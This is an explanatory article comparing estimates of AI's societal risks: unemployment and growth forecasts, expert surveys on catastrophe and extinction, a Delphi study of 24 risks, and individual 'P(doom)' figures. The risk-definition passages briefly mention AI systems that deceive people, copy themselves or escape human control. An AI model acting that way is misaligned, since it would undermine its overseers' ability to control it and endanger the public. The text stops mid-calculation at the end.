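# How large are the societal risks from advanced AI? Estimates, arguments and ways to test them

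## What is being estimated and by whom

Societal risk from AI is the chance that AI harms a whole society, for example through mass job loss, large-scale deaths, the end of democracy or human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years.

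These estimates measure different things. Amodei was talking about people out of work, and Acemoglu about total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital, which is the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. A country could see both high unemployment and small productivity gains. As Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, automation can spread widely and still add little to productivity if machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. The two men do disagree, since Acemoglu expects firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, but comparing their headline numbers does not show by how much.

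### Kinds of harm

People often use "risk from AI" to mean several harms at once. According to Quartz's summary, Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers bioterrorism, autocracy, labour upheaval and the concentration of wealth.

Most economic forecasts deal with lost jobs and income, which can be measured in several ways. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, can grow quickly while workers lose out, as in one future that Amodei described to Axios, where the economy grows 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that has no job. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are in the labour force. An unemployed worker who stops looking for a job is no longer counted in the unemployment rate and appears only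 as a fall in participation. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and the public about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they told any respondent who expected a world where nobody works or looks for work to enter an unemployment rate of 0%.

AI could also cause a single disaster. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei pointed to cyberattacks that could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. It counts an AI-driven event as a harm event if it kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage.

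In the same survey, a global catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two routes to a catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Many of the "p(doom)" odds that researchers and executives quote in public refer to something in this range, though speakers often don't state the exact outcome or date.

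Power can become concentrated or authoritarian without any deaths or lost output. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create, and he worries about what happens if they lose it. Although Acemoglu forecasts only modest productivity gains, he thinks people should be discussing the growth of corporate power and monopoly. LEAP made part of this worry checkable by asking how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian by 2040. Two are classed that way now, China and Russia. This measure would not count a country that kept its elections while a few companies came to dominate it.

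One harm can lead to another. Acemoglu argues from history that revolution would be a danger if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work. Adding the probabilities of job loss, political breakdown and mass death would therefore count some futures twice.

### Four choices behind an estimate

A percentage means little until the reader knows the outcome, the threshold for counting it, the time horizon, the policy response assumed, and whether the estimate is conditional on another event happening first.

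Estimates can differ more than tenfold depending only on how severe a harm must be to count. The median expert in LEAP gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050, but a 5% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by then, even assuming that AI advances rapidly.

Differences in time horizon are easier to miss. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen...*. He and his chief executive, Amodei, could both be right, even though the remark reads as a rebuke, because Amodei's window of one to five years, counted from May 2025, runs to May 2030. The horizon is just as easy to overlook in estimates of rare events. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, while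 a 10% risk between now and 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

Every estimate also depends on an assumption about what governments will do, usually an unstated one. Amodei said he was speaking out hoping to jolt the government and other companies into preparing. If they prepare and unemployment stays low, that will not prove that the danger was imaginary. Some LEAP respondents doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Karger and colleagues asked about policy directly. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median economist expected a government job guarantee to raise US labour force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points and a universal basic income to lower it by 2. That 4-point difference is larger than the gap between the economists' central forecast for 2030 and their forecast under rapid progress. However,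 people who stop working because the state supports them have not suffered the same harm as people whom nobody will hire.

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true, while an unconditional one also accounts for the chance that the scenario doesn't. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an "extreme" path on which nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed by 2030. The paper gives no probability for this path and states that its scenarios are not predictions. Its model also leaves out catastrophic risks and political effects, so even the extreme path covers only the economic part of societal risk.

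### Who makes the estimates

The leaders of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, can know what their unreleased systems can do, how much computing power they plan to buy and what work their customers hope to automate. They also sell these models, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse him of hype.

Some estimates come from company staff, who see how models behave in testing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company, as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press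 but express fear in private. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, some company leaders understate their fears in public.

Academic economists know how long earlier technologies took to change the economy and what employment statistics can and cannot detect. Few of them can examine a model before its release. AI policy researchers, who mostly work at think tanks and research institutes, know the laws and agencies through which a government could respond.

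Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. Most of those in the survey by Karger and colleagues earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. They are practised at starting from how often similar events have happened and at expressing their uncertainty as probabilities. It is much less certain that these skills carry over to events that are decades away and have no close precedent.

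Policymakers publish few probabilities of their own, but they know best which measures they are preparing. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two days after the LEAP wave closed, so no respondent could have taken the suspension into account.

These groups overlap. Anton Korinek, the lead author of the scenarios paper, is an economist and works for Anthropic. Survey labels also suggest broader groups than the surveys cover. The "AI industry professionals" in the survey by Karger and colleagues are research and engineering staff picked at random within each company, so the group does not represent chief executives. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only 2 of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that list. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the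 survey, which took eight hours on average. The team reweighted the economists by experience and continent to resemble the people it had invited. It did not reweight the smaller groups, so their results describe the people who answered, not their professions.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, to separate beliefs about AI's capabilities from beliefs about its effects. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and better than humans at most tasks in the rapid one. LEAP also asks for forecasts under slow and rapid progress.

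| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take an expert a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve things like solar cells | AI finishes years of research in months or even days |
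| Household robots | Robots load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do so in any US home as fast as most people | Robots do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

A capability counts only if some AI system has it, the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time on the task, and the system is typically at least as reliable as people who do the work for a living.

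The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how widely people use it. Regulation, social norms or the slow work of fitting new tools into existing organisations could hold back diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

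Progress may well be uneven, with software advancing much faster than robotics. Karger and colleagues therefore asked which description a panel of experts would pick as the best overall match at the end of 2030. The resulting probabilities include some uncertainty about how the panel would judge uneven progress, as well as uncertainty about the technology itself.

### Combining the scenarios

If exactly one of the scenarios comes true, the overall chance of a harm follows from a standard identity of probability theory:

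P(harm) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(harm given scenario)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben agree completely about the technology. Both put the chance of slow progress at 50%, moderate progress at 30% and rapid progress at 20%. Anna thinks the chance of some disaster is 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 40% if it is rapid. Each of Ben's figures for disaster is a tenth of hers.

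Anna: 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 0.5% + 1.5% + 8% = 10%

Ben: 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.05% + 0.15% + 0.8% = 1%

Anna's and Ben's estimates differ tenfold, although they agree about how fast AI is likely to improve. Four fifths of each total comes from the rapid scenario, which both think unlikely, so a small change of view about that scenario affects the total more than a large one about the others. Carla accepts all of Anna's disaster figures but is certain that progress will be slow. Her estimate is 1%, the same as Ben's, but for a different reason. New evidence of fast progress should therefore raise her estimate a lot and his only a little.

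The identity holds for one person's beliefs but not necessarily for survey medians, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next. Multiplying a group's median scenario probabilities by its median conditional forecasts therefore gives at best a rough check on its overall median.

The term P(harm given scenario) also depends on several factors, including adoption, the policy response and the ability of institutions to cope. Adoption matters much more for some harms than for others. A cyberattack on a power grid needs only one capable user, but for AI to put millions out of work, thousands of firms have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. Delay at any of these steps gives workers time to adjust.

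## Expert estimates of deaths, disasters and democratic decline

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP as a three-year survey that asks the same people new questions about AI roughly once a month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered an early round (97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 staff of AI companies), along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Wave 9, the round on major risks, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

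Economists make up only about a fifth of the experts, so the pooled median could hide scepticism among them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. That comparison predates the Wave 9 questions about mass deaths, and the published highlights of Wave 9 pool all the experts, so economists may still differ from the rest on catastrophes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

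### Harm events and global catastrophes

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. The experts' figure is equivalent to a constant chance of about 4% a year. A single airliner crash could meet the threshold for a harm event if AI caused it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. Transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon ranked lower.

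The experts consider global catastrophes far less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their overall estimates, which assume no particular scenario, with the median forecast of four leading AI models.

| Chance that AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
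| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

With rapid progress, the experts' figure is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Even the slow scenario carries a 2% risk by 2100, possibly because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030, leaving seventy years in which AI could still become very powerful.

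The AI models gave higher figures than the experts at every time horizon, but their estimates varied, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for 2050. These estimates are also doubtful as a second opinion, because models learn from human writing, including a good deal about AI risk.

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Institute also calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the risks from other causes were substantial on their own.

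If AI risk is 2% under slow progress and makes up 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, though dividing medians gives only a rough estimate. The risk from everything else is around 5% under both slow and rapid progress. The experts apparently don't expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from other catastrophes, for example through better medicine against pandemics.

### Checking the experts' overall estimate

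Weighting the LEAP figures by the chance of each scenario gives an overall risk to compare with the experts' direct answer. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress a 14% chance. LEAP gives no catastrophe figure for moderate progress, but for 2050 it should lie somewhere between the 1% for slow progress and the 5% for rapid. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the overall risk by 2050 is:

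0.14 × 5% + 0.86 × 1% = 1.6%

If moderate progress is as dangerous as rapid progress, the result depends on how likely it is. Assume a 48% chance of moderate progress and a 38% chance of slow progress:

0.14 × 5% + 0.48 × 5% + 0.38 × 1% = 3.5%

This calculation mixes medians from two surveys and is only an illustration. Still, the experts' direct answer for 2050, 2%, falls inside the range. Their direct answers for 2030 and 2100 also fall inside the same method's ranges (0.2% to 0.65% and 3.1% to 7%, respectively), so the answers are reasonably consistent.

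Now take someone who is much more confident about the technology and puts rapid progress at 80% and slow progress at 20%:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 80% would roughly double the experts' 2% risk estimate, and certainty would raise it only to 5%. Greater confidence in rapid progress therefore can't alone explain a 25% estimate of the risk by 2050. Someone who gives that estimate must also think rapid progress is far more dangerous than the median expert does, expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario, or be estimating the risk of a milder outcome.

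### Authoritarian backsliding and cybercrime

The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040, without assuming anything about AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in the group (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

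These are large numbers for countries of this kind. If each of the eight had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian by 2040, the chance of two or more doing so would be 25% and the chance of three or more about 6%, close to the experts' estimates. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, and that rapid change widens the range of political outcomes. The highlights of Wave 9 include no matching figure for slow AI progress, so it is hard to tell how much of the 25% the experts attribute to AI. Some of it may reflect worries about democracy unrelated to AI.

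The cybercrime forecasts are easier to check because the FBI publishes the losses that people report to it. Those losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Median expert forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

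Respondents expected AI to help mainly with deception, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the forecasts imply slower growth to 2031, at about 14% a year under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress. If losses continued to grow at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more under rapid progress.

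### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences.

One AI Impacts question asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who received this wording. LEAP's experts also gave 5% to a much milder outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, though the AI Impacts question had no end date.

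AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for three of the four versions of the question put to respondents, and 10% for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

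Wording mattered much more for the questions about dates. Researchers who were asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others were asked about occupations instead, and they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of almost 70 years. They caution that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill.

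According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to the question itself because they see the focus on speculative futures as a distraction from present harms such as discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI. Few named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

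The 2023 answers are also getting old. LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but someone could hold that policy view whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the extinction question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, still uses the 2023 survey as its human benchmark.

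### A Delphi study of 24 risks

LEAP and AI Impacts asked people for forecasts and then summarised them. A Delphi study adds a written discussion. Participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers in further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and the extra rounds can clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions. But participants can persuade each other of something false, since the procedure doesn't compare their answers with events.

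Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. They invited 826 people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and from participants' nominations of colleagues; 163 of these completed the survey. They recruited the rest through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

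For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Between 1 and 99 casualties counted as substantial, while more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. The scale covers ten areas of harm, several of them intangible. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, also lists "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state as catastrophic. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

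The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
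|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

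The researchers note in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the 24 figures overlap and should not be added together. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon fits both of the first two rows.

### Why the Delphi figures are so high

LEAP's experts thought that, if a harm event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Treating the medians as if they could be multiplied gives 62% × 25%, or about 15%, for a harm event by then. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, by September 2030, although its death threshold is 20,000 times higher. An AI disaster that kills a million people would also be a harm event in LEAP, so on deaths the Delphi figure ought to be much the smaller of the two. (If the one-in-four was meant as an overall chance, LEAP's figure is 25%. That is still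 surprisingly close.)

Part of the explanation is that the Delphi scale counts intangible harms. It's hard to see how false information would kill a million people within five years, but easier to see how it might contribute to a "global breakdown of truth and trust". This explanation works less well for weapons and cyberattacks, which got 21%, because their most obvious harms are deaths and financial losses.

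The two surveys may also count financial losses differently. LEAP's question is about an event, while Saeri and colleagues asked about harm over five years, which can include losses that build up slowly. They first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. On LEAP's slow forecast, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI will cause only some of those losses, but an expert who adds up losses in this way could reach $100 billion without imagining any single disaster.

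The panels differ as well. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, let some of them nominate themselves, and had them rate the risks they work on. They acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the AI Impacts extinction question was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The wording and the year differed too, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The Delphi study's margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, covers only chance variation in who answered and does not account for a panel that leans towards worried people.

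How the answers were collected and summarised probably matters too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, giving catastrophe 20%. The Delphi figures are also means, while LEAP's are medians, and a few very high answers raise a mean but barely affect a median. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. A similar ratio would put the Delphi panel's median at about 7%, compared with its mean of 21.5%.

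The published summaries don't show how much each of these explanations contributes. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can calculate the medians. To separate deaths from intangible harms, they would have to ask a new question. They describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies, and note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher death threshold, such as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, produced much lower estimates.

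Until then, the Delphi study is better evidence of which risks specialists take most seriously than of how likely a million deaths are. Even the ranking doesn't clearly separate the top risks. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

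### Individual "P(doom)" figures

"P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI leads to disaster. These estimates circulated mostly among AI researchers until September 2026, when Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams that are among the highest from people who have worked at AI developers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The table also includes Hubinger's estimate and two older ones, from Amodei in 2025 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2023.

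| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade | none stated |
| Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none stated | someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) |
| Williams | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
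| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |
| Christiano | about 50% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI | someone builds powerful AI |

The six numbers estimate different outcomes under different conditions, so their average, about 36%, isn't the probability of any particular outcome. Williams's figure applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown, and his overall estimate could be far below 70% if he thinks such a world unlikely. Christiano gave 50% for an irreversible mess and about 20% for extinction in the same essay, so his place in the ranking depends on which number a reader picks. Details also get lost when people repeat these figures. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute describes his figure as the chance of human extinction within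 the next few decades.

Even estimates of the same outcome would be hard to average. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he would say 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Averaging the lower figure with those people's own estimates would count their views twice.

The people on such lists are also not a representative sample of any profession, because they are included only if they chose to give a number and someone found it worth repeating. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no percentage, so a list of P(doom) figures would either leave him out or still show his 2023 estimate.

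## Forecasts for jobs, growth and inequality, and what the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts about the economy are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because they refer to statistics that governments publish every year. The most detailed set so far comes from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 27 research and engineering staff at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 through February 2026. They usually combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts".

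### How the survey worked

Respondents first gave the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast US statistics for 2030 and 2050, including growth, labour force participation and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. Growth figures are yearly averages over the preceding five years, so the 2050 growth forecast covers 2045 to 2049.

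For each statistic, respondents gave an unconditional forecast and three conditional ones, one each for slow, moderate and rapid progress. For some statistics, they also gave ranges, but only for the unconditional and rapid-progress forecasts. Each range left a 10% chance that the true figure would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above.

This design makes some contradictions easy to spot. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't expect 5% overall. The researchers wrote to experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent or implausible, let them revise, and dropped any forecasts that still contradicted each other in this way. This changed the results only slightly; economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress, for example, fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

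Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for the quality of their written reasoning. The prizes did not depend on accuracy, which nobody can judge before 2030.

The economists who finished the survey were younger and more European than those invited. Those with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of invitees but only 26% of respondents. The researchers therefore gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, and the largest individual weight was about 13 times the smallest. The weights noticeably changed some forecasts. Under rapid progress, they lowered economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%, and their growth forecast from 4.0% to 3.5%. Both changes are well within the economists' own ranges of uncertainty, but they show how much a few senior respondents can affect the results.

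### Large advances in AI, small changes in the economy

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The AI experts' averages were almost the same (38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%). Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Individuals differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the economists put slow progress at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

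The average economist gives a 61% chance to at least moderate progress, in which AI handles almost all five-day freelance software jobs and robots work in any US home. Yet the median economist expects economic growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% over the five years before the survey. The median economist also expects total factor productivity growth to rise from 1.0% to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, and unemployment to stay at about 5%.

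The forecasts for each scenario explain why. The median economist expects growth to 2030 of 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

Economists expect faster AI progress to raise growth, but moving from slow to moderate progress adds only 0.6 percentage points to their growth forecasts. Their written reasons for expecting such a small increase included slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of electricity and chips.

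Whether these growth forecasts are "close to trend" depends on what they are compared with. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House's Office of Management and Budget, at 2.8%, is more optimistic than the economists. For the late 2040s, the economists' 2.5% looks like a substantial boost compared with the two other forecasts Karger and colleagues found, 1.3% and 1.6%.

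The same is true of labour force participation, which economists expect to fall from 62.6% to 61.0% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress, expects about 62% in 2050. Ageing alone doesn't obviously explain this large gap of almost four points, because the CBO also takes ageing into account.

### What rapid progress would do

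The table compares median forecasts for 2050. The starting values date from 2023 to early 2025.

| | Starting value | Economists, unconditional | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
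| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,600 | $93,200 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Several figures in the economists' rapid scenario have precedents in US history, although the combination would be new. Karger and colleagues note that growth last exceeded 3.5% a year over a decade from 1992 to 2001, that workforce participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and that the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939.

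Small differences in growth also add up, so by 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' unconditional forecast ($54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion). Workers would get 45% of the total instead of 50%, but a rough calculation puts their total pay about 13% higher ($24.6 trillion instead of $21.9 trillion), with a smaller proportion of adults earning it. This fits with the economists' forecast that the typical household would gain from rapid progress while the richest tenth gained more.

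The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists but a lower income for the typical household. Both groups forecast total factor productivity growth of 2.5% a year, so the AI experts' extra growth would have to come mainly from investment in machines and computing. That would fit their low forecast for labour's share of income, though respondents may not have checked their growth and productivity forecasts against each other.

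The surveyed economists disagree with popular warnings about which workers are most at risk. In the "extreme" path by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment rises sharply among cognitive workers. If progress is rapid, the surveyed economists expect blue-collar work to shrink most, from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar work stays at about 20% and care and service work grows from 46% to 57%. The rapid scenario includes robots that can run a factory and fix plumbing, which may partly explain these forecasts. Superforecasters expect white-collar work to fall to 16%.

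Karger and colleagues also compared the economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations with a measure of how many of each occupation's tasks language models can speed up, and found no relationship. The comparison is weak because each respondent saw only ten of the occupations, but it provides no evidence that economists expect the jobs most exposed to chatbots to disappear first.

The central forecasts come with wide ranges. With rapid progress, the median economist's range for 2050 runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. Combining all the economists' distributions gives about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the labour force. Some economists also mentioned war, social collapse or a loss of control over AI as reasons why growth could be very low, and a median growth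 forecast of 3.5% does not reflect these possibilities.

### Where the figure of ten million jobs comes from

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would cost about ten million jobs by 2050. Respondents never gave this number. The researchers calculated it from the participation forecasts, starting from a rate of 62% in February 2026:

Fall with rapid progress: 62 − 55 = 7 points

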